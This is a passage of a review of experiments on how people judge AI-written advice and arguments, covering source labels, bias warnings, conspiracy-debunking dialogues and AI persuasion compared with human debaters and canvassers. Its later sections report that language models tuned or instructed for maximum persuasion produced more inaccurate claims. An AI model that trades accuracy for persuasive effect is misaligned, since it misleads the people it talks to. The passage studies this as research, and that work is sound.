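Participants who thought they were talking to a human rated their partner as more neutral, by 0.68 on a seven-point scale. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for about 4 of the 6 extra points. But participants rated neutrality after the conversation, so being persuaded may have made their partner seem more neutral, rather than the other way around.

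### Judging the author and judging the advice

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, measured opinions of a source separately from opinions of its advice. In July 2025 they showed 1,502 US adults fictional conversations in which somebody asked for health advice. Depending on the group, the advice came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. No participant talked to an AI. The conversations covered whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze one's eggs. The advice ratings below come from the first two topics.

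| | Nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence of the source (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Should the patient take it? (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |

People rated the nurse higher than the AI nurse on every measure, but the gap was smaller for questions about the decision than about the source. It was 13% of the scale's length for competence, 10% for credibility and 5% for whether the patient should take the advice. The scales differ, so this comparison is rough, but someone who had asked only about competence would have overestimated how much the label affected what people thought the patient should do.

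The content of the advice mattered at least as much as its source. Some participants read advice that fitted common expectations, such as seeking emergency care for chest discomfort. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. When participants rated whether to take the advice, they scored the expected version 0.28 points higher than the surprising one, and the nurse's advice 0.16 points higher than the AI nurse's. They discounted surprising advice by about the same amount whichever source it came from.

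Describing the AI as a specialist didn't improve its scores. The AI nurse and ChatGPT scored about the same, although participants read either that the AI nurse was built for health care or that ChatGPT wasn't. Each participant saw only one source, so people may not have noticed what ChatGPT lacked. The exception was people who were sceptical of doctors and confident in managing their own health. The more sceptical they were, the more competent they found the AI nurse, although the correlation was only 0.18.

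Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared what people say about an AI before and after reading its advice. They took 20 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 answer them too, giving it one of his replies as a model for style. They then divided 642 people into three groups:

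| What participants saw | Chose the AI |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their true sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without sources | 53.7% |

The last two rows show that telling people who wrote each text reduced the AI's share by about 7 percentage points. It also changed how useful they found the same advice. On a seven-point scale, participants rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points more useful than GPT-4's when the sources were visible and 0.11 points less useful when they were hidden, though the second difference is small enough to be due to chance.

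The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret because the question also changed. People who saw only the dilemma said whom they would prefer to receive advice from, and the others said which advice was more useful. A person may well prefer to take a marriage problem to a human and still find the AI's advice more useful, and neither answer would show what she believed.

### A forecast from an AI

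Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, found a small advantage for the AI label. Just before the Paris Olympics in July 2024, they asked 273 people, most of them involved in football, handball or field hockey, how likely one team was to win each of up to 24 matches. Some matches came with a probability labelled as an expert's and others with one labelled as an AI's. The researchers had calculated both from betting odds and then made them somewhat too high or too low.

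On average, the high figures were about 15 percentage points above the low ones, and participants' estimates were 4.75 points higher after seeing a high figure than a low one. Participants therefore gave the figures a weight of about 0.32. The weight was about 0.36 for the AI's figures and 0.27 for the expert's, but the difference could be due to chance. These forecasts came without reasons, so the label could have a larger effect here than it could with Gallegos and colleagues' messages.

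Participants were also slightly more confident in their own forecasts after seeing a figure from the AI, by 0.1 on a six-point scale. This difference was statistically significant, but it came almost entirely from field hockey, where it was about 0.3. It was not significant in football or handball. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and there is no obvious reason why an AI's forecast would be more reassuring for field hockey than for the other sports.

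When asked afterwards which figures had helped most, 29% of participants named the expert's, 17% named the AI's and 51% said neither had. Yet participants had moved at least as far towards the AI's figures as towards the expert's, and even those who said neither had helped had moved towards the figures they saw. Asking only which source people found more useful would have wrongly suggested that the expert influenced them more.

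### A human label and bad arguments

In all these experiments, people read advice or arguments of reasonable quality. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, also tested poor ones. They asked US participants online (505 after exclusions) to judge the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half contained a fallacy. In one, the writer argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition.

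Each participant saw either the same label throughout or no label. The researchers asked participants to rate the logic of each comment from 1 to 5 and, at the end, to rate their trust in the commenter.

| Label | Logic of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
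| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

Sound comments scored about the same under every label, averaging 3.84. Readers rated them about 1.4 points above fallacious comments when they saw no label, but only about 0.5 points above when they saw a human label.

The human label changed the ratings, so prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain this result. If the AI label had made people more critical, they should have rated fallacious comments lower with that label than with no label, and they didn't.

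Less careful reading seems to explain the effect of the human label better than added credibility does. Added credibility should have raised the ratings of sound comments too, which had room to rise because 3.84 is well below 5. Less careful reading would not change how a sound comment looks, but a fallacious one may look fine until the reader stops to think. Participants who saw either of the mainly human labels also finished about three minutes sooner than the others, or six seconds sooner per comment. This fits Petty and Cacioppo's claim that a source can affect how closely people examine an argument. The less careful readers were about as confident in their judgments as those who saw the AI labels.

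Nahar and colleagues drew all their comments from a collection that people had written with AI assistance, so "human with AI assistance" was the true label. People who saw that label were among the worst at spotting fallacies. They took it to mean that an AI had polished a human's ideas, and "AI with human assistance" to mean that a human had refined an AI's ideas. Readers trusted the human commenter somewhat less when told an AI had helped, but they weren't any more critical. In Karabelnicoff and Madsen's study of office emails, a note about editing by ChatGPT also had only a modest effect.

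Three LLMs (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) judged the same comments and gave much the same ratings whatever the label. Gemini was the best of the three at separating sound comments from fallacious ones, with a gap of 1.24 points between their ratings. The gap was slightly larger for people who saw no label, so the participants could find the errors.

The researchers had helped participants, though, by introducing them to logical fallacies beforehand, and half of the comments contained one. Someone reading real comments is unlikely to be looking for fallacies, so without a label she may read as casually as the participants who saw the human label. In that case, removing the human label would make little difference. People may also hold a human commenter to a lower standard, treating "we've always done it this way" as ordinary conversation and not as a failed proof. The ratings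 can't rule this out, and they don't show whether anyone came to believe the comments' conclusions.

### What labels do to true claims

Labeling content as AI-generated can make people less likely to believe it even when its claims are true. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two survey experiments in which 11,044 respondents judged political news posts with AI-generated images. The label correctly made people doubt that the images were authentic, but it also made them less likely to believe the posts, including those whose claims were true.

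Labelling some AI images made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic, which is partly reasonable. Suppose half of the images on a website are AI-generated and the website labels half of those. Of every 100 images, 25 carry a label, and 25 of the other 75 are also AI-generated. A reader should therefore put the chance that an unlabelled image is AI-generated at 33% instead of 50%. But she would be wrong to conclude that an unlabelled image probably shows what the post claims, because an authentic photograph can easily accompany a false story.

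Lin and Zhang (*Journal of Science Communication*, March 2026) found that a notice saying an AI had generated a text about science made correct texts seem less credible and false ones more credible. Their 433 participants judged both kinds of text with and without the notice.

General distrust of AI can't explain both changes, since it should have made every text less credible. The notice made readers worse at telling true texts from false ones, rather than just more reluctant to believe what they read. Nahar and colleagues found no comparable loss among people who saw the AI label. Their readers could find a fallacy in the text itself, whereas someone who doesn't already know the science may have to judge a false text by its tone. Perhaps people expect a different tone from an AI than from a person, but the crossover doesn't show what they expected.

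### Why the experiments disagree

The findings differ partly because researchers measured different things. People often rate an AI as less competent or say they would rather ask a human, but these opinions only partly carry over to what they do with a message. In Landrum and colleagues' study, the nurse's lead over the AI was largest for competence, smaller for credibility and smallest for action. In the Olympic study, people called the expert more helpful but followed the AI's figures at least as closely. Ballot and colleagues, however, measured belief itself and still found a difference.

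The quality of the message probably matters too. GPT-4o's policy messages used evidence and cited experts, so readers could judge more than who wrote them. In Nahar and colleagues' study, labels had no effect on sound comments but a large effect on fallacious ones. If this holds more widely, experiments that use only well-argued text will underestimate how much labels influence people when they read other text. The taxpayer would then be most at risk from a bad explanation that she thought an accountant had written. Message quality can't explain why Ballot and colleagues' results differ from those of Boissin and colleagues, since both used capable LLMs that argued from evidence.

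The expertise a label implies explains less than one might expect. Gallegos and colleagues described both the AI and the human author as experts, which may be why the results for the two were close. Landrum and colleagues compared an AI with a licensed professional, and the professional did better. But the human in Ballot and colleagues' study was a communication student without medical credentials, and Nahar and colleagues gave their human commenters no credentials. People seem to give a human some credit that has little to do with knowledge of the subject. They may assume the human is honest or neutral, or they may be in the habit of reading other people charitably.

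A simple explanation for the results of the two debunking experiments is that many of Boissin and colleagues' participants never pictured a human. Suppose that thinking the partner is human adds 6 points to the drop in belief. If only the 45% who clearly described a human had thought they were talking to one, the average difference would have shrunk to 2.7 points. If everyone whose description was too short to tell had also thought so, it would have been 4.7 points. Differences this small are easier to miss. However, Boissin and colleagues found that people who took the expert for a human changed their beliefs no more than people who took it for an AI, which counts against this explanation.

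Ballot and colleagues suggest two other reasons. People may be more wary of AI when their own health is at stake, and they may have become more wary of it after disappointing experiences with chatbots and years of bad news about them. The timing of the studies only weakly supports the second reason. Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, while Landrum and colleagues found a preference for the nurse in 2025, but those studies also differed in subject and in what they measured. Gallegos and colleagues recommended repeating their experiment as people get used to AI. Doing so with the same messages would show whether the label has come to matter more.

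## What changes when people think an AI is biased, error-prone or intelligent?

When people are told that an AI wrote a message, they judge it by what they already think of AIs. Researchers have also tried to change those views, for example by telling people that an AI is politically biased or makes things up, and then measured how much it influenced them. A warning that ChatGPT was biased against people's own party made it about a quarter less persuasive. Warnings that AIs can make mistakes have had smaller or less certain effects.

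### A warning about political bias

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. All of them agreed with at least one of six statements that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for US citizens. Each participant discussed one such statement with ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, over three rounds. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

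A quarter of the participants saw no warning before the conversation. Another quarter read a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them and aren't definitive sources on contested issues. Of the rest, Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. Half of this group also read about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. They also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed.

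| Warning | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| General | about 1.17 | about 2% |
| Biased training data | 0.93 | 23% |
| Biased training data and Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% |

The margin of error for the heaviest warning runs from 16% to 40%. The figures for the general warning follow from a regression in the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) and are compatible with anything from no effect to a loss of about 17%. Among participants who had strongly agreed with their misconception, 34.4% gave it up completely with no warning, compared with 22.1% after the heaviest warning.

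Most of ChatGPT's persuasive effect remained despite the warnings. Participants who suspected it of having an agenda were partly right, since the researchers had told it to persuade them, but the view it argued for was that of academic economists. If the economists are right, the warnings left people further from the truth than they would otherwise have been.

### Tuning out or arguing back

Distrust could have made the conversation less persuasive in several ways. People might have stopped paying attention and judged the claims by their source, as Petty and Cacioppo would expect of someone with little motivation to examine the arguments. They might have dismissed the evidence, or listened closely to rebut it.

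DiGiuseppe and Robison looked for signs of argumentativeness and dismissiveness in 2,010 transcripts. They measured how much participants wrote, and had another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, compare pairs of transcripts and pick the participant who showed more of each. After the strongest warning, participants wrote more and argued more. There was little sign that they became more dismissive, although the researchers found dismissiveness harder to measure reliably.

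So people who distrusted the AI still engaged with what it said. This seems to differ from Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which a listener gives less weight to the word of a less trusted adviser and has no need to argue. DiGiuseppe and Robison think motivated reasoning best explains the pattern, because the warning gave people a partisan reason to defend what they already believed.

We can't settle this from the transcripts, because being unconvinced may make people argue more. GPT-4.1 also replied to whatever participants wrote, so those who argued more got different arguments. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much distrusting a source reduces the effect of the same argument.

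The warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the participant's misconception was in line with their own party, which also suggests that participants didn't reason carefully about the bias. In Young and de‐Wit's model, a source is more convincing when it argues against its own side. Suppose a Republican who supports rent control hears an AI that supposedly leans left argue that rent control doesn't work. Rent control is usually a left-wing policy, so the AI's supposed bias should make its argument more credible. Participants may have taken the warning to mean that the AI was against people like them, without considering which side it was arguing for. Some may not have known which party tends to favour which policy.

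### Discrediting AI before a misleading article

The political warnings made people resist claims that economists accept. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested whether warnings could make people resist misleading claims. It measured people's general trust in AI-generated information separately from the influence of a particular article.

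The article argued for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The researchers had asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for a one-sided case and edited the result. In the first experiment, with 603 Americans, the byline named either ChatGPT or an invented person, Alex Kennedy. Before the article, some participants who saw ChatGPT's name read a passage praising AI's knowledge and safeguards, while others read one explaining that AIs absorb human biases and make false claims. Others saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer, after the article, that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. A control group read about a retiring radio host.

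The second experiment, with 620 Americans, used a new article full of invented experts and statistics. The critical passage was longer and warned about fake evidence and people who use AI to mislead. Some participants instead read a short correction after the article. It said fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it summarized the main criticisms of the theory. Others read both the critical passage and the correction.

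After reading, participants rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics and answered eight questions about their trust in AI-generated information.

| Added to the article | General trust in AI-generated information | Share of the article's influence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Praise of AI (experiment 1) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Disclaimer (experiment 1) | No clear change | 10%, not significant |
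| Criticism of AI (experiment 1) | Lower | 11%, not significant |
| Criticism of AI (experiment 2) | Lower | 30%, not significant |
| Correction (experiment 2) | No clear change | 43% |
| Criticism and correction (experiment 2) | Lower | 76% |

The percentages in the last column can be calculated from Spearing and colleagues' published test statistics if the groups were equally large, but the paper doesn't report them. Each percentage compares a group with people who read the article labelled only as ChatGPT's. The difference between those people and the control group counts as the article's full influence.

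Spearing and colleagues conclude that criticizing AI lowered general trust but was not enough to reduce people's reliance on the article. The second conclusion is uncertain. In their second experiment, the criticism reduced the article's influence by an estimated 30%, close to the 28% reduction in persuasion after the heaviest political warning. But each group had only about 100 people, compared with more than 500 in the political experiment, so the margin of error runs from roughly zero to 60%. The correction's effect was statistically significant and the criticism's was not, but the difference between the two effects was not significant either.

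They also suggest that the criticism may have worked only when a correction backed it up, or that the correction worked better once people distrusted the source. Neither explanation is needed to account for the estimates. Criticism alone removed 30% and correction alone removed 43%. Together they removed 76%, close to the 73% expected if the two effects added up.

### Trusting AI less but believing it anyway

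The critical passages lowered general trust by about 0.4 standard deviations in both experiments. The heaviest political warning lowered DiGiuseppe and Robison's measure of general trust by only 0.10, yet it clearly changed what people believed after the conversation. A fall in general trust therefore poorly predicts how much less people will believe a particular claim.

Someone who thinks an AI is biased about politics may still trust it on recipes and spelling, so a question about trust in AI generally will capture little of that distrust. People who have just read that AIs invent facts may report less trust because the passage is fresh in their minds, even if they forget it while reading an article.

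Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants became more sceptical but knew too little economics to find the flaws in the article. This would explain why they missed the errors, but not why the article still influenced them. Readers who can't judge an argument have more reason to discount it when they trust its source less. Perhaps participants gave little thought to the source while reading. This would fit the finding that the article influenced them about as much under Alex Kennedy's name as under ChatGPT's.

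Spearing and colleagues also propose that discrediting a source may work best on people with moderate knowledge, who can find counterarguments but may not bother to unless something makes them suspicious. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that the effect of their warnings depended on how much participants said they knew about the topic.

### Crediting an AI with intelligence or feelings

The kind of mind people think an AI has may also affect how much of its advice they take. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults in July and August 2024 to rate, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. The average rating was 59 for the ten states related to intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, and 12 for the ten related to experience, such as happiness and fear.

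The same participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice really came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' own answers. When it contradicted them, they switched to it 58% of the time.

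People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent switched more often. Those who rated its intelligence 10 points higher switched about 3 percentage points more often, at least among people who credited it with few feelings. Colombatto and colleagues call this relationship strong. They have good evidence that it exists, but it is small compared with how much people varied in how often they switched. People who credited ChatGPT with more feelings switched slightly less. Those who thought it more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't take more of its advice (−0.10).

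These correlations don't show that thinking an AI is intelligent makes people follow its advice. Good answers from ChatGPT in the past may lead someone both to rate it as intelligent and to take its advice. People may also infer its intelligence from how willing they were to follow it, although intelligence ratings were similar whether participants gave them before or after the population questions. Several of the intelligence items, such as "knowing", also come close to asking about expertise, so part of the result may be that people take more advice from an adviser they think knows the answer.

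Researchers have to change such beliefs to find out whether they affect behaviour. In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting LLMs as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2025). The companion video raised ratings of LLMs' cognitive abilities to 5.00 out of 7, from 4.47 in the other groups, and ratings of their emotional abilities to 2.15, from 1.62. But people who watched it trusted LLMs' outputs less than people who watched the tool video did.

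In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to a new sample of 604 people, who then answered eight hard factual questions with help from answers written by GPT-4o. Participants chose the AI's answer 77% of the time after the companion video and 76% of the time with no video, a difference well within the margin of error.

This is consistent with Colombatto and colleagues' data, in which seeing LLMs as more intelligent and seeing them as more capable of feeling went with opposite changes in advice-taking. The companion video increased both perceptions. Even if it had increased only perceived intelligence, a rise of half a point on a seven-point scale would correspond to only about 3 percentage points more switching, which Chen and colleagues could easily have missed.

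The machine video did make people less likely to accept answers that contradicted themselves. Chen and colleagues had put contradictions in half of the AI's answers, for example by saying that divers can visit a sunken city and then that diving there is banned. Participants who had watched the machine video accepted 57% of the contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups, and were no less willing to accept consistent ones. This would probably help people avoid mistakes outside the laboratory, but it couldn't in the experiment, because contradictory answers were right as often as consistent ones.

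### Expertise or honesty?

Most of these attempts to change people's opinion of AI concerned its expertise. ChatGPT's disclaimer says that the chatbot makes mistakes. In Spearing and colleagues' first experiment, the praise was mainly about how much AIs know, and the criticism was mainly about how often they get things wrong. Believing that an AI is intelligent is also close to believing that it is an expert. The belief that an AI has feelings is harder to classify. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, which could lower their estimate of its expertise or its honesty.

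The political warnings came closest to questioning honesty. An AI trained on slanted material could lean to one side without anyone intending it, but Altman's donations suggest a motive. Mentioning the donations made little difference, so knowing which way an AI leans may be enough to put people on guard, whatever the cause. The critical passage in Spearing and colleagues' second experiment also touched on honesty by mentioning people who use AI to mislead, and its estimated effect was larger than in the first experiment. But that passage was also longer and described the kind of fake evidence the article contained, and the difference between the experiments could be due to chance.

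None of the experiments measured people's estimates of expertise and honesty separately, so it is still a guess that doubts about an AI's honesty reduce belief more than doubts about its expertise. The guess would make sense for the taxpayer. She presumably knows already that AIs sometimes make mistakes, so she would learn little from being told so. Hearing that the firm behind this one profits from a "yes" would be more informative, because it concerns the specific answer she is reading.

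### Do warnings make people doubt true answers?

A warning that only lowers the taxpayer's trust in the AI should lower her belief in its true and false claims alike, since she doesn't know which are right. For her to doubt only the false ones, the warning has to make her examine the AI's claims more carefully, and she has to be able to tell when one is wrong.

An experiment from January 2024 suggests that this can happen. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people in the US 18 general-knowledge questions with answers from GPT-3.5. A third of the answers were true, a third contained subtle errors and a third contained obvious ones. In one answer, the colour of the sun became neon green. Half of the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. They all rated the answers' accuracy from 1 to 5:

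| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle errors | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious errors | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in the false answers but not in the true ones, and it didn't stop people from liking or sharing the false ones. ChatGPT's similar disclaimer had no clear effect in Spearing and colleagues' experiment, but it appeared only once, after an article on a subject that few readers knew well. The warning in this study appeared 18 times beside short answers, some of them absurd, and the researchers asked directly about accuracy.

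DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning also did little to stop people from accepting what economists regard as true, but their specific warnings about bias did stop people from accepting it. Spearing and colleagues gave their critical passages only to people who then read a misleading article, so their experiments can't show whether the passages would have made people doubt an accurate one. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that labels on AI-generated images can reduce belief in true claims, but a label gives readers no particular reason to look for errors.

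The value of a general warning also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, two-thirds of the answers were false, and the warning lowered ratings of subtle errors by 0.16 points. If an AI instead gave nine true answers for every subtly false one, a drop of 0.02 points in the rating of each true answer would cancel that benefit, assuming that doubting a true answer is as bad as believing a false one. The experiment was too small to rule out a drop four times as large.

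## What changes minds in a conversation with an AI?

Someone talking to an AI for the first time can judge it only by the conversation. Researchers have varied such conversations one feature at a time to find out what persuades people. Facts and arguments seem to matter most, while friendliness alone and personal details about the listener matter much less. But people are poor at spotting false claims, so even a listener who responds to evidence may be trusting the AI to get the evidence right.

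### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summed up each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Over three rounds, the model then argued against the theory and the evidence each participant had given. A control group talked to the model about something else, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

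In the first experiment, run in January 2024, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group. In the second it fell by 12.3 points more. People lost about a fifth of their initial confidence, and those in the first experiment hadn't regained it ten days or two months later. Most of them hadn't given up the theory either. Only 27% ended below the midpoint of the scale, and Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* reports the same reservation from the psychologist Robbie Sutton. (These figures come from the original article. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues published corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the overall estimate is still about 20%.)

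Costello and colleagues concluded that many conspiracy believers will change their minds if the counterevidence is good enough. But the AI was also polite, wrote a lot, and is regarded by some people as neutral and well informed, which may also have helped persuade them. People who trusted generative AI more beforehand changed their minds more, but even among those with minimal trust, the typical estimated drop in belief was about 10 points.

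### Removing one ingredient at a time

To separate these explanations, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,290 people, using GPT-4. One version repeated the 2024 method. In four others, the researchers either told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, told the AI to inform rather than persuade, or told it to be brief, which roughly halved the length of its replies. Two more changed how belief was measured, in case participants had only conceded that some of their evidence was wrong. None of these six changes made a reliable difference.

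The conversation lost most of its effect only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning. Belief then fell by 3.8 points, compared with about 11 in the standard version. An earlier preprint of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, described this version as having no effect. Some of the 3.8-point drop may not be due to what the AI said, because belief also fell slightly in the 2024 control groups and this experiment had no control group.

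This version shows roughly how much the AI's word changed people's beliefs without reasons, because the AI still told them that their theory was false. Someone who starts out 80% sure of a theory and drops to 76% has reacted as a Bayesian would to a bare "no" from an adviser who is right 56% of the time. A drop to 69%, as in the standard version, would fit an adviser who is right 64% of the time. But an AI that avoids the evidence someone has just laid out may seem to have no answer to it, so its word might count for more when nobody expects an argument.

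The six changes that made no reliable difference may still have mattered somewhat. Costello and colleagues chose group sizes that would give them an 80% chance of detecting a change that halved the effect. Groups that size gave them only about a 30% chance of detecting one that reduced it by a quarter, which is roughly the reduction that DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about political bias produced. So people may somewhat discount what an AI says when they know it is meant to change their minds.

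The experiment shows that friendliness isn't enough without facts. An AI that couldn't use facts presumably had to rely on warmth, stories and appeals to feeling, and these achieved little. But the experiment doesn't show that facts would work as well without friendliness, because none of the versions combined good evidence with rudeness. Presenting the exchange as a debate changed what participants expected, but the AI's instructions stayed the same.

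In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2 and 903 people, the effect also persisted when participants received a single message tailored to their belief. A back-and-forth conversation therefore doesn't seem essential, at least when the AI already has the person's reasons for believing the theory.

### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared 19 LLMs in conversations with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI that argued for it. On average, the conversations moved them about 9 points. The researchers estimated how much various changes added:

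| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Sending the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |

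The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about equally large, so the 3.5-point difference between them presumably comes from OpenAI's training after the initial phase. That is more than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Choosing among candidate replies also brought a small open model to the level of the older GPT-4o, but it added only about 0.6 points to models that companies had already trained extensively.

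Every AI in this study could respond to what people wrote during the conversation. The 0.4-point gain is the added effect of giving the AI personal information, such as the person's initial rating, their written explanation of it, or their age and party. The small gain is therefore consistent with the conspiracy experiments, in which the AI addressed each person's own reasons.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested eight sets of instructions for the AI, and the one that emphasized facts and evidence worked best. Simply telling the AI to be as persuasive as it could worked better than telling it to use moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, or deep canvassing, which first draws out the listener's views. The weaker result for deep canvassing fits the conspiracy results, since deep canvassing depends heavily on listening.

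The researchers then had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more of these claims also tended to produce more persuasion, at about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but with so few sets of instructions it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99. The instructions also had other effects, such as making the AI argue sooner. Across all the conditions, the number of claims explained about 44% of the variation in persuasion that the conditions produced.

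Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, whereas in *Just the Facts* one message was enough. The amount of information may explain the difference. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes, long enough to read many more facts than fit in 200 words.

### More facts, less accuracy

An AI with search access rated 81% of the claims in the political conversations as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made the AIs more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older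 one.

Hackenburg and colleagues picked out the conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, its training and its instructions. These moved people by 15.9 points and contained 22 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. So a person in one of the selected conversations received roughly 15 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with 5 and 1 in an average conversation.

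The inaccurate claims may not be what persuaded people. An AI that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of accurate ones and start using inaccurate ones. The researchers favour this explanation, partly because telling one model to use made-up information didn't make it more persuasive. That test was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

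### Against debaters and canvassers

Human persuaders also use facts, but they type slowly. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared people with several LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, between October 2025 and May 2026. In text conversations, each persuader argued for one of ten UK policies, such as keeping the monarchy. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was a human or an AI.

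The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the top performers from a persuasion tournament among such workers, and canvassers from a fundraising firm. They also included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies and did about eight hours of paid research. Later, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

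| Human persuaders | Change in attitude (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The changes are relative to people who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The coached debaters did slightly better than before, but the improvement could be due to chance.

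The AI normally wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell about twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation.

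Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver. Judging by their own figures, this can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the number of claims debaters made per conversation by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies that coached debaters made only about five. Yet they were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. If going from 12 to 37 claims adds about 4 points, and each doubling adds the same amount, going from five to 12 should add about 3. The debaters must have made up for this difference, perhaps by choosing better claims or explaining them better.

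In another experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.4 pence and the AI by 17.2 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. (A later revision of the paper puts the AI's lead at 14.7 pence instead of 10.8.) The researchers had told the AI to explain what donations achieve, but listeners also rated it higher than the canvassers on six other ways of encouraging donations, such as stirring emotions, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to facts. Donations are also an indirect measure of belief, because someone can be sure that a charity does good work and still choose not to donate.

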